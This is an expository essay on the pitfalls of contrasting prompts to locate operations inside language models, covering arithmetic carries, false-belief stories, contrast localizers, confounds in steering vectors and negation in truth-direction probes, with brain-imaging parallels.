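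*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early dispute over such shortcuts. For a study by Kosinski, an assistant wrote forty new stories so that models could not have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children. Ullman made small changes to familiar stories that remove the false belief. In one original, a character finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. In Ullman's version the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the originals but did not account for the change. Using new stories rules out the recall of particular texts, but the stories can still follow a familiar plot. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so this result is more useful as an example of the test than as evidence about current models.

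Later researchers have built such variation into their materials. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses 192 passages that Trott and colleagues wrote from 12 templates, with 16 versions of each. The versions vary whether the character saw the object move, whether the last sentence mentions a belief, which location is mentioned first, and which is mentioned last. With this balance, a model that always names the most recently mentioned location should be right about half the time in either condition.

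*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) goes further, using stories designed so that a model can't succeed through recency, copying or familiar templates. It also summarises *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open models in which Trott and colleagues found that larger models respond more strongly to what a character is in a position to know. This finding makes the crudest shortcuts less likely in large models, but it doesn't show which method they use, because a model that only checks whether Anna leaves would also respond to the difference between the first two columns of the table.

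### Checking from behaviour

Correct answers don't show which method a model used, because different methods can give the same answer to every question. A psychologist could test whether people take longer on sums that require carrying, but a language model runs the same layers for every token, so the time it takes reveals little about its method. Several other checks can still rule out methods.

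The simplest check is to measure the model's accuracy in both conditions. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) begins with stories in which the character's belief is true, to distinguish models that can't follow the story from those that follow it but don't attribute beliefs. High accuracy with false beliefs and low accuracy with true ones suggests that the model has a fixed preference for the object's first location. High accuracy in both conditions rules out that preference, but the model could still be choosing a location based on whether the character left.

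Errors can reveal more about how a model adds than correct answers do. A model that omits the carry in 37 + 45 will answer 72. A model that combines a bad estimate of size with the right last digit might answer 72 or 92. Frequent answers of 92 would count against column addition, because two digits add up to at most 18 and so never carry a 2. Answers such as 81 and 83 would suggest a fault in the last digit. Feucht and colleagues produced errors of this kind by zeroing two neurons that register whether a sum is odd or even, which shifted probability towards neighbouring answers.

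Item variants can test for recall in arithmetic too. There are about 800 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, far more than an 8-billion-parameter model could store one by one. Success on a random sample of them would rule out simple recall on those sums, but the model might still recall the answers to short, common ones. Changing the wording is also useful, since a model that adds in the same way whatever the wording should use the same components. Mamidanna and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B doesn't. They reduced the model to a small set of connections that was enough for bare sums. On "The sum of A and B is", the reduced model reproduced every answer that the full model got right. On a word problem about John's and Jane's cookies, it reproduced only 0.5% of the full model's correct answers, although the full model was right 99.8% of the time. The researchers think that word problems need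 extra components for understanding language. Whatever the reason, evidence about bare sums doesn't show how the model handles the same sum in a story.

Prompts that the model answers incorrectly need separate analysis, because the operation may still occur in them. Nikankin and colleagues looked for their circuit using only prompts that the model answered correctly, which is a sensible way to find what produces right answers. But the model seems to have used the same method on the prompts it got wrong. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect prompts, the incorrect ones matched more heuristic neurons on average, though those neurons supported the right answer slightly less.

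Feucht and colleagues found a clearer case in Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 82% of month questions correctly with offsets of up to twelve months. Most of its errors came when the answer passed December, which suggests that the model has trouble converting the sum to a month. When the researchers transplanted activations from wrongly answered month questions into addition prompts, the model produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so it had often done the addition correctly before failing at the conversion.

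A researcher can therefore compute one difference vector from the correct items and another from the failed ones. If the two vectors are nearly the same, the contrast may reflect only the wording of the prompts, or the model may perform the operation in both groups and go wrong afterwards on the failed items.

### Reading the wrong token or layer

Even if the model performs the operation, a researcher can miss it by reading activations in the wrong place. For bare sums, the last token is a reasonable choice. Mamidanna and colleagues replaced each token's activation after the first 15 layers of Llama-3-8B with its average over many sums that had the same token in that position, which removed information about the other numbers. They then let the last token receive information from the other tokens only in layers 15 and 16, counting from 0. On sums of three numbers, the model still gave 99.5%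 of the answers it had originally got right. The arithmetic can therefore take place entirely at the last token from layer 15 on, and a researcher who compared that token's activations at layer 10 would miss it.

A researcher can also miss a representation by reading activations too late. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted the starting month at the last token just before the MLP of layer 18, the answer changed as predicted in over 95% of cases. Immediately after that MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower. By then the model had begun to combine the month with the number of months to add, so a researcher would find mainly the result there.

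Stories about beliefs are harder, because the relevant facts appear well before the question. A model might compute where Anna thinks the keys are while processing the sentence in which Ben moves them, and store the result in the activations at that position. Attention could then retrieve "drawer" from there when the model processes the question. In that case, the difference in activations at the last token would contain the location but not the computation that selected it.

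Attention in these models carries information only forward, so the activations in two prompts are identical up to the first word that differs. If the stories diverge where Anna leaves or stays, the operation that distinguishes them can appear only from that point on. With 50 remaining tokens and 32 layers, that still leaves 1,600 places to look. At the usual 5% threshold, about 80 would show a significant difference by chance even if the condition had no effect. A researcher can guard against this by choosing the place using half of the stories and testing it on the other half.

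## When the baseline performs the operation too

Even if a model carries on every target prompt, by whatever definition of carrying the researcher uses, the difference in activations can miss it. Subtraction removes whatever the two conditions share, including the carrying if the model also carries on the baseline prompts. A shared-operation baseline is one on which the model performs the operation that the baseline was meant to exclude. Careful matching makes this problem more likely, since a prompt that resembles the target in every other way probably triggers much of the same processing.

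### How much of the operation remains

Write r for how strongly the baseline engages the operation relative to the target, so that w₁(b) = r·w₁(t) in the additive account. If nothing else differs and the operation has no interactions, then

h(t) − h(b) = w₁(t)·u₁ − r·w₁(t)·u₁ = (1 − r)·w₁(t)·u₁

The difference contains only the fraction 1 − r of the operation's contribution. In the earlier example with two units, where the operation contributes (3, 0), this gives:

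| r | Difference | What remains of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | All of it |
| 0.75 | (0.75, 0) | A quarter |
| 1 | (0, 0) | Nothing |
| 1.2 | (−0.6, 0) | A fifth, with the sign reversed |

At r = 0.75 the difference still has the right direction, but it is hard to detect. The standard error of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so a researcher needs 16 times as many prompts to detect an effect a quarter of the size with the same confidence.

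At r = 1 the result is the same as if neither condition performed the operation, so a null difference is not evidence that the operation is absent. *An Antidote to the Imager's Fallacy* warns of a related problem in brain imaging, where a region may fail to reach significance only because the measurements there are noisy. It calls regions "in limbo" when they do not differ significantly from either the baseline or the clearly active regions. Collecting more data can settle whether a noisy region is active, but the difference will still omit an operation that both conditions perform equally.

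At r = 1.2, the target prompts engage the operation strongly, but the baseline engages it even more strongly, so a researcher would probably conclude that the target prompts suppress it. The ratio is negative if the baseline pushes the activations in the opposite direction, as "Hate" may do for "Love". The difference then overstates how strongly the target prompts engage the operation.

In practice, r is an average. It is also 0.75 when the model performs the operation fully on three quarters of the baseline prompts and skips it on the rest. If an operation has several steps, r can differ between them, and the difference vector then changes direction as well as length.

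### How a baseline comes to share the operation

The baseline task may also require the operation. For example, a model that follows the schoolbook procedure on "32 + 45 =" still has to check for a carry, even though there isn't one. So r is 1 for the check and 0 for adding a carried 1 to the tens column.

Subtracting this baseline removes the checking for a carry but leaves the result of the check, because a carry is due only in the target. The difference vector could then separate the two conditions perfectly without showing the units that do the checking, and a researcher looking for those units would instead find the ones that store the result.

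A baseline without the check for borrowing has to be a different kind of task. *Arithmetic in the signing brain*, a brain-imaging study of deaf signers and hearing non-signers, included one. Participants judged whether equations were correct. Some required borrowing, such as 41 − 8 = 33, and others were simple subtractions, such as 8 − 6 = 2. In the baseline task, they saw strings such as 03 = 03 = 03 and judged only whether the digits were the same. Subtracting brain activity during the simple problems from activity during the difficult ones would remove any check for borrowing that people make in both. Subtracting activity during the digit-matching task instead would keep the check, along with the rest of the arithmetic. A more distant baseline shares less of the operation with the target but also differs from it in more ways.

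A model may also perform the operation on a baseline that doesn't require it. In the story where Ben moves Anna's keys while she is away, suppose the target prompt ends with the question of where Anna will look for them, and the baseline ends with the question of where they are. The answer to the second question doesn't depend on Anna's beliefs. But the two prompts, and so their activations, are identical up to the question. If the model infers what Anna believes as it processes the sentence in which Ben moves the keys, it does so in both prompts, and r is exactly 1 at that point in the story. The activation difference can then reflect only what the model does once the questions diverge, such as retrieving the stored belief.

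A model could plausibly do this, because training rewards it for predicting how texts continue, and a story about moved keys often continues with someone looking in the wrong place. Changing the story doesn't necessarily help either. A model that tracks what characters know may do so for Anna whether she leaves or stays to watch. The difference in activations would then reflect where she believes the keys are, in the drawer or the bag, rather than the process of tracking her knowledge.

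A baseline can even engage the operation more strongly than the target does, for example when a researcher wrongly assumes that harder prompts elicit more of it. Suppose the target prompts ask for products of six-digit numbers and the baseline prompts ask for products of two-digit numbers. A small model might compute the short products but output only a plausible-looking number for the long ones. Checking accuracy would reveal this problem, but it would not reveal that a control story describes more beliefs than the target story, which might engage belief tracking more strongly even if the control never asks about beliefs.

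### Rest as a baseline in brain imaging

Brain researchers met the same problem even when the baseline was a person lying in the scanner doing nothing. In *When zero is not zero*, Stark and Squire (2001) compared rest with other baselines, including a task in which people judged whether digits were odd or even. Activity in the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain that includes the hippocampus and supports memory, was substantially higher during rest than during several of the alternatives. When they used rest as the baseline, the activity they could attribute to memory tasks shrank, disappeared or even changed sign, as in the last three rows of the table above.

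A plausible explanation is that people remember things while they rest. *Searching for a baseline* (2001), a review, starts from the observation that many unrelated tasks reduce activity below its level at rest, and considers the possibility that rest involves a specific set of mental operations. In *Medial temporal lobe BOLD activity at rest predicts individual differences*, Wig, Grafton and colleagues scanned 50 healthy young adults and found that medial temporal activity during rest predicted how good their memories were.

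The size of the distortion depends on the baseline. In *Baseline conditions and subtractive logic in neuroimaging*, Newman, Twieg and Carpenter (2001) had eight people discriminate between speech sounds, and compared this task with rest, monitoring tones and passive listening. The amount of activation they found for the same task changed with the baseline.

Later guides therefore recommend giving people a baseline task instead of letting them rest. *A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer for Preoperative Language Mapping* objects to rest partly because nobody can control or monitor what a patient is thinking about. *A Guide to Designing a Memory fMRI Paradigm for Pre-surgical Evaluation* suggests an active task that removes attention, language and movement from the comparison, but adds that the task should not activate the hippocampus. To follow this advice, researchers must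 already know which tasks use the hippocampus. Brain researchers have some independent evidence from patients with hippocampal damage, but researchers studying a new language model usually have nothing similar.

A language model has no resting state, because it computes nothing until it receives a prompt. The nearest equivalent may be the average activation over ordinary text, which ojorgensen subtracted to separate story topics. With this baseline, r would be low for an operation that ordinary text rarely requires, such as carrying, but close to 1 for one that almost all text requires, such as working out grammatical structure. The average would therefore be a poor baseline for studying operations of the second kind.

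### How a contrast localizer selects units

Neuroscientists often locate a system such as the brain's language network separately in each person, by finding the places that respond more to one set of stimuli than to another. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied three of these contrast localizers to language models. The one for language works as follows:

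1. Give the model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve invented non-words, cutting both to at most twelve tokens.
2. Record the value of every unit at the output of every layer, at the last token.
3. Calculate a t-value for each unit.
4. Rank the units by t-value and keep the top 1%, which is 1,310 of the 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.
5. Set those units to zero and measure how much performance falls, then do the same with an equal number of units chosen at random from the rest.

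The t-value in step 3 comes from Welch's t-test:

t = (mean in target − mean in baseline) / √(s²ₜ/nₜ + s²ᵦ/nᵦ)

Here s² is the variance of the unit's values within a condition and n is the number of prompts in it. A large t-value means the unit's averages differ a lot compared with how much its values vary from prompt to prompt.

When both conditions involve the operation, the numerator of the t-value shrinks. For example, a unit's value might rise by 2 when the model performs the operation and otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1. With ten prompts per condition and a baseline that lacks the operation, the unit's t-value would be about 4.5. If the baseline engages the operation at three quarters of its strength, the t-value falls to about 1.1. Even if the conditions had no effect on any unit, the top 1% would have t-values above about 2.55 by chance, so this unit would probably not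 be selected.

The localizer always selects 1% of the units. If the baseline also performs the operation, the relevant units can drop from the top of the ranking, and the localizer then selects other units instead. Only step 5 of the procedure could reveal this mistake.

### Language, arithmetic and beliefs

AlKhamissi and colleagues studied 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters, using ten in each experiment. They used two localizers besides the one for language. The first is for the multiple demand network, a set of brain regions that become more active as many kinds of task get harder, and compares 100 hard arithmetic problems with 100 easy ones. The second is for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, and compares ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or writings. For these two, they averaged the activations over all tokens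 of the prompt instead of using only the last.

The next table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the ten models in each experiment, calculated from the scores AlKhamissi and colleagues report for each model.

| Localizer | Test | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences against non-words | Three language benchmarks | 73.3 | 44.8 | 70.9 |
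| Hard against easy arithmetic | MATH, four-choice mathematics questions | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| False beliefs against false photographs | False-belief questions from ToMi, with two choices | 61.7 | 50.9 | 53.8 |

For language, removing 46 of Gemma-2B's units (0.125%) lowered its average score from 69.7 to 45.4. Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with little but the word "fool" after losing its top 1% of units. When the same number of random units were removed instead, it still wrote that the fox jumps over the lazy dog.

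But this contrast, where the localizer had the most success, also required it to distinguish the least. Sentences have familiar words, grammar and meaning, and strings of non-words have almost none of these, so r is probably low for many operations at once, and the contrast hardly isolates one. The researchers note that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails at any task given in words.

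For arithmetic, they report specialised units in three of the ten models. In one of them, Phi-3.5-Mini, removing the selected units lowered accuracy from 40.3% to 32.1%, while removing random units raised it slightly. They had expected units for demanding reasoning to matter most on the hardest questions, but Phi's accuracy fell by 14 points at the easiest of the five levels and by under 5 at the hardest. This may be partly because its accuracy on the hardest questions started only 7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, which left little room for it to fall. Several other models, including Falcon-7B and Llama-2-7B, were close to guessing throughout, so removing units from them could reveal little.

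The results for beliefs are similarly mixed. In four models, removing the selected units lowered accuracy on false-belief questions by 14 to 16 points, while removing random units lowered it by 4 to 10. Accuracy on true-belief questions hardly changed in most of these models, so the damage was not general. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, removing the selected units made little difference, while removing random units lowered accuracy from 82% to 47%.

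Two of the other models may not have been reasoning about beliefs. Llama-3.2-3B got 10% of the false-belief questions and 93% of the true-belief questions right, as it would if it nearly always named the object's real location. Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, with 98% of the false-belief questions and 42% of the true-belief questions right. Neither model is well suited to finding units that track beliefs, whichever baseline is used.

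### A wider test with a different result

Jamaa and colleagues, who include AlKhamissi, repeated the arithmetic and belief experiments on a larger scale, testing 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used the same localizers, which compared 10 false-belief stories with 10 false-photograph stories, and 100 hard sums and subtractions with 100 easy ones. They set 1% of the units to zero and measured accuracy on three benchmarks about false beliefs and three involving mathematics or reasoning, two of which use images.

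In addition to the top units, they removed random units, drawn 15 times for each model, and "bottom" units, which they describe as the least active during the task. They chose the bottom units by taking the lowest t-values. A unit that responds equally in both conditions has a t-value near zero, while the lowest values are negative and belong to units that are higher in the baseline or become more strongly negative in the target condition. The bottom units therefore also distinguish the conditions, in the opposite direction, so they are not the natural control that the least active units would be.

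Removing the top units did not cause a significantly larger loss than removing the controls on any benchmark. On MATH, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing either the top or the random ones. On all three belief benchmarks, removing the arithmetic localizer's top units lowered accuracy more than removing the units that the belief localizer had selected.

The lack of a significant effect on the two benchmarks with images means little, since each comparison includes only five models. The other results are harder to dismiss, because if the localizers had found the units responsible for each ability, the belief units should have mattered more for beliefs than the arithmetic units did.

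The results don't flatly contradict the earlier ones, because the two studies differ in several ways. AlKhamissi and colleagues counted whichever answer the model gave the higher probability, whereas Jamaa and colleagues required it to produce the letter of the right option. A model that can no longer match letters to options would fail the second test even if it could still predict where Anna will look. Jamaa and colleagues also used only false-belief questions, so a model that had merely switched to naming the object's real location would seem to have lost the ability to track beliefs.

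### Whether a shared baseline explains the failure

Easy arithmetic clearly shares operations with hard arithmetic. In the version of the task for people, hard problems have results above 20, such as 18 + 5, and easy ones have results below 10, such as 4 + 2. AlKhamissi and colleagues made both harder for the models, drawing numbers from between 100 and 200 for hard problems and from between 1 and 20 for easy ones. If the two numbers in an easy problem are drawn independently, just over half of the additions have results above 20 and would count as hard in the version for people.

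AlKhamissi and colleagues give 7 + 15 as an example of an easy problem, but it requires a carry, as do about 45% of the easy additions. The hard ones require 0.95 carries on average, because they have two columns where a carry can occur. If a model used the schoolbook procedure and carried with the same strength each time, r would be about 0.48, and the contrast would lose nearly half of the carrying.

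The localizer is meant to find units for demanding reasoning in general, not for carrying, and r may be higher for such reasoning. People work harder on 151 + 192 than on 7 + 15, but both may be easy for a language model. In that case, the contrast would mostly reflect the size of the numbers.

For the belief stories, the answer depends on what the operation is. In one belief story, the Garcia family leaves a tied game because of rain, expecting a postponement, but the game resumes and ends 5–3. The question is whether the family believes the score is 5–3. In one control story, novels from the early 1900s describe a country's prosperity, and then a plague ruins its economy. The question is whether the novels portray the country as wealthy.

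If the operation is attributing a belief to a person, the control lacks it, unless the model treats the novels as a record of what their authors thought. Both stories require keeping an outdated version of events separate from the current one, so if that is the operation, r is close to 1. Neuroscientists chose the control because it shares this requirement, so that the contrast would leave only the thinking about minds. But a model may have no separate process for minds and may answer both kinds of question by looking up who or what recorded which version. The contrast would then remove the process that the model needs for the belief benchmarks, and ablating the selected units would have no special effect on its performance there.

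This fits the weak effect of the belief units, but it doesn't explain why the arithmetic units did more damage to performance on the same benchmarks. Neither hard nor easy sums involve a story, so comparing them could neither identify story-related processing nor cancel it out. Perhaps the arithmetic localizer selected units that matter for almost every task.

Sharing by itself also doesn't explain the damage from the bottom units on MATH. It would if r were above 1, because the units that perform the operation would then have negative t-values and rank at the bottom. But that would require easy sums to engage mathematical reasoning more strongly than hard ones do, which nobody has shown and which seems unlikely for models that can do both.

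Jamaa and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that the stimuli were too limited. With ten stories per condition, chance could account for much of the selection, and AlKhamissi and colleagues suspect that the small number is why their belief units were scattered across the layers. Sample size is a weaker explanation for the arithmetic localizer, which used 100 problems per condition, but those problems covered only addition and subtraction, while MATH includes geometry, algebra and probability. Jamaa and colleagues propose adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. For beliefs, they propose adding a second contrast, between 48 stories about pain and 48 versions without it, and keeping only the units that both contrasts select.

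They also looked only at layer outputs. Nikankin and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues found arithmetic in neurons inside the MLPs, in one case mostly in 28 neurons. A small group of neurons can spread its result over hundreds of output units without changing any of them enough to reach the top 1%. The language localizer worked with the same kind of units, so reading only outputs can work, but it may be a serious flaw when the operation is narrower.

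Setting units to zero could also have produced the pattern. If a unit's activation is normally far from zero, zeroing it may disrupt the model whatever the unit's role. This could explain why zeroing the bottom units and the arithmetic units did so much damage, even if both baselines were faultless.

The published results don't show which of these explanations is right, because Jamaa and colleagues used only one baseline for each ability, one kind of unit and one way of removing units. Running the localizer with digit matching instead of easy sums as the baseline would help distinguish between them, particularly if it selected different units and removing those units lowered scores on MATH.

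## When the prompts differ in more than the operation

Even if a model carries a digit on every target prompt and on none of the baseline prompts, the difference vector also includes every other difference between the two sets. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which automates writing contrasting prompts, lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as common differences between such prompts. An unwanted difference that varies with the condition is a confound. Better prompts remove some confounds, but others follow from the operation itself.

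### Which differences averaging removes

The unwanted difference in pair i is m + eᵢ, where m is the same in every pair and the eᵢ vary around zero. Averaging over N independent pairs shrinks the varying part to about 1/√N of its size in a single pair but leaves m unchanged. For example, averaging doesn't remove the difference in digit size that comes with carrying.

Researchers can partly choose whether a difference belongs to m or to the eᵢ. In the work of Panickssery and colleagues, for example, the activations always grouped by answer letter. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) therefore randomises which letter marks the answer that shows the behaviour. With 300 pairs, this shrinks the letter's contribution to roughly 6% of its size in a single pair. Using each letter for that answer in exactly half of the pairs removes the contribution completely,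 provided it is the same size in every question.

Randomising letters doesn't help when the model's own answers define the condition. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). On the contradiction items, the models studied almost always output "contradiction" when they succeed and "entailment" when they fail. Subtracting failures from successes therefore mostly captures a preference for one label rather than the intended improvement in reasoning. More items of the same kind would only measure that preference more precisely. One proposed remedy is to balance the two labels within the successes and within the failures.

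Differences in topic can cause the same problem. In a small experiment on ten concepts, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares two datasets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. With the skewed data, a vector computed by subtracting a grand mean had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. It scored 0.306 on a steering benchmark, compared with 0.565 for the natural mix. Using topic labels to remove the topic component from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so topic probably accounts for most of the loss.

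The comparison also depends on what researchers average over. To find signs that a model registers when it is being tested, some researchers contrast prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that read like ordinary use. They usually use benchmark questions and casual user requests, which also differ in format, as *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) points out. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) puts identical task text inside several versions of each framing and finds that the ranking of the models changes with the framing. Averaging over more framings can therefore repair the comparison, but adding more tasks cannot, because all the tasks under one announcement share its wording.

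Differences in difficulty are harder to remove, because adding an operation usually makes a task harder. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to separate true from false statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For simple statements about where cities are, the probes were nearly perfect from the early layers. For equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", they became accurate only at much later layers. At a middle layer, a model may therefore have finished processing an easy baseline prompt while still processing the harder target prompt. The difference in activations would then reflect how far the processing has progressed, as well as any operation that only the target requires.

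### Reading the difference as words

Tuomi's method for converting activation differences into token scores can expose some confounds. He applies it at a chosen position in every layer and reads the highest-scoring tokens, which correspond to the first prompt, and the lowest-scoring tokens, which correspond to the second. The method involves no training.

His main example compares "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. In the middle layers, the activation at "was" gives the same bland words for both prompts, such as "not", "made" and "more". Subtracting the "cold dog" activation from the "hot dog" one gives "fried", "crispy" and "delicious" from layer 8 on. Reversing the subtraction gives a list that includes "grooming" and "Bark", because Phi-2 continues "The cold dog was" as a sentence about an animal. Its most likely continuation has the dog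 shivering in the snow.

Tuomi meant this pair to separate food from animals, but the adjectives also differ in temperature. To measure the effect, he built three directions from other nouns: edible things minus ordinary objects, pets minus the same objects, and hot things minus cold ones. At layer 20, the hot-dog difference had a component of +21 along the first direction, −20 along the second and +15 along the third, so temperature was a substantial part of it. Yet when he moved the cold-dog activation along the temperature direction alone, the model still predicted an animal. Using the whole difference as a "food" direction would therefore include a sizeable component that doesn't help the model choose between food and animal.

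The word lists can also miss information. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest-ranked food word at the position of "dog" was only about 60th, although a probe trained on other food and animal nouns classified "hot dog" as food with near-certainty. The method detects only what aligns with the vocabulary, so a large confound can produce no recognisable word. A clean list of food words therefore doesn't prove that the difference contains only food.

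### Matching tokens and positions

Small differences in wording can have large effects on the difference vector, depending on where they occur. Tuomi first tested the effect of a capital letter, using as a reference the difference at layer 20 when both prompts began with "My grandmother said that". Without this opening, the difference between "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" had a cosine of 0.85 with the reference. When he changed only the second prompt's "The" to "the", the cosine fell to 0.64, and the highest-ranked food word dropped from near the top of the list to around twelfth place.

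The capital letter matters so much because it is in the first token. In Phi-2, as in many transformers, the first token's activation is much larger than the others, about twenty times as long at layer 8. Changing that token can affect every later position through attention. "The hot dog was" and "the hot dog was" mean the same thing, but the difference between their activations had a length of about 40 at layer 20, compared with about 68 for the food contrast. Tuomi recommends starting both prompts with the same few words and putting the intended change after them. In this example the problem was temporary, since all three versions gave clear food words by layer 24.

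A difference in the token at which the activations are read matters even more. Tuomi wrote prompts about spending an afternoon reading a novel or watching a lecture and finding it extremely "boring" or "dull". To find the difference between the novel and the lecture, he compared the activations at the last word. When both prompts ended in the same word, the difference had a length of 3 to 5 at layer 1, and the word lists from later layers included words like "literary" and "readers" for the novel and "lectures" and "students" for the lecture. When one prompt ended in "boring" and the other in "dull", the length at layer 1 was 30. The lists then consisted mainly of word endings such as "ly" and "ers", and words related to the novel and the lecture appeared only at layers 30 to 32, the last few in the model.

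If the context contributes a component of length 4 to a vector of length 30, and the rest of the vector is perpendicular to that component, the context accounts for less than 2% of the squared length. The two adjectives are close synonyms, so matching prompts for meaning cannot replace matching the token itself.

Prompts of different lengths cause a related problem, because the model's activations also depend on a token's position. Tuomi compared sentences about real inventors with sentences about invented ones, and "Ludvig von Vogelkirche" is seven tokens longer than "Nikola Tesla". For the real names, the difference in activations gave facts, such as "alternating" for Tesla's work on alternating current. For the invented names, it gave only fragments of the name. He got the same result when he paired each real name with an invented one of the same length, so length doesn't explain it. He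 also found that real and invented names differ more in overall activation than two real names do, but he is more careful about this finding because unequal lengths could have inflated the difference.

The model was also less certain on the prompts about invented inventors, as one would expect if it had nothing to recall. A better-matched pair of prompts is about the heights of Mount Cook, which exists, and Mount Silverhorn, which doesn't. The model was almost equally confident about both, with entropies (a measure of how spread out a prediction is) of 2.14 and 2.36. The difference still gave "volcano" and "climbers" for Mount Cook and only round numbers for Mount Silverhorn. Uncertainty alone can't explain that result, though it comes from a single pair.

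### Matching the prediction

The model may be about to predict different words even when the token at the reading position is the same in both prompts. Tuomi's example compares "The capital of Japan" with "The currency of Japan". At "Japan", the model predicts "is" for both prompts, and the difference in activations gives general words about places for the first and about money for the second. One token later, at "is", the difference gives answers instead, with "Tokyo", "London" and "Paris" for the first prompt and "yen", "dollar" and "yuan" for the second. The earlier position is therefore better for studying how the model handles the relation, because the answers obscure it at the later one.

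For addition, this rule counts against pairing "37 + 45 =" with "32 + 45 =", whose answers are 82 and 77. A better baseline might be "32 + 50 =", which also gives 82 but needs no carry. This removes the confound that misled Mueller and colleagues, where the tens digit of the answer changed along with the carry.

But the new baseline has a different second number, and its tens digits add up to 8 instead of 7. The part of the answer to the left of the ones digit equals the sum of the tens digits plus the carry, so if two sums differ in the carry, they must also differ in the tens digits of the question or in that part of the answer. Averaging doesn't help, because this is true of every pair. No two sets of two-digit sums can differ only in the carry, so a researcher has to choose which of the other two differences to accept.

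### How far the examples generalise

Tuomi's matching rules are plausible, and his measurements show that breaking them can do damage, but not how often it does. He wrote the pairs himself, chose the most illustrative of several hundred readings for the paper, and judged by eye whether a list of words made sense. His tests of the first, last and next tokens all used Phi-2, with one or two examples each. A model many times larger might recover from a stray capital letter sooner, or not be affected at all.

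He did test whether the words themselves carry over from one network to another, by running four contrasts through five versions of Pythia-410M, a still smaller model. The versions differed only in the random numbers from which training started. On average, two versions' top-ten lists shared only one or two tokens, an overlap of 0.08 when the number of shared tokens is divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. For a contrast between growing up in Paris speaking French and growing up in Tokyo speaking Japanese, one version listed "Québec" where another listed "Belgium". For some contrasts, most of the entries were fragments of words.

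In all 20 combinations of version and contrast, however, the difference favoured words for the intended concept over words for its opposite, even though the particular words varied. This is a reason to specify in advance which words should rise and which should fall, because someone who reads the list first can come up with an explanation for almost any ten tokens.

### True statements and negated statements

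When two properties always occur together in the prompts, no inspection of the pairs will separate them. Researchers discovered such a case in their search for a "truth direction", the difference between a model's activations for true and for false statements. Many of them used simple claims about cities:

| Statement | True? | Do the city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
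| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |

The columns agree in the first two rows, so a contrast built only from affirmative statements can't distinguish a model that registers truth from one that registers whether the two names go together. The columns disagree when the statements are negated.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared affirmative and negated statements in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for affirmative statements was opposite to the one for negated statements. The two directions were perpendicular further on and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents both truth and a second feature, which they call close association, and that the relative prominence of the two varies.

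They also considered whether the model represents only how probable a text is. For the affirmative city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. For the negated ones the correlation was −0.63, since the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". But probes trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverged, so the models must represent something about truth beyond probability.

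Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the idea of two features into an equation. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average for statements of that topic and type, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction that reverses under negation. Subtracting false from true gives

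- 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements
- 2(t_G − t_P) for negated statements

Averaging the differences over equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves 2t_G. If the average includes only affirmative statements, adding more of them does not reduce t_P.

The equation also accounts for what Marks and Tegmark saw. The dot product of the two differences is 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²), so the differences point in broadly opposite directions when t_P is longer than t_G, are perpendicular when t_P and t_G are equally long, and point in broadly the same direction when t_G is longer.

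Bürger and colleagues tested their directions in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, on topics not used to estimate the directions. They measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. For t_G, it was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. For t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones, so t_P ranked the negated statements almost perfectly backwards. *Social Priors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.0 on each kind of statement for the general direction in a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

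Two years later, Poulis and colleagues found that layer 12 is a transition point. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on affirmative city statements were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 they systematically labelled true negated statements as false and false ones as true. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and by the middle layers t_G dominated. A researcher who trained a probe at layer 7 on affirmative statements alone would therefore find a "truth direction" that classified such statements almost perfectly but mostly tracked something other than truth.

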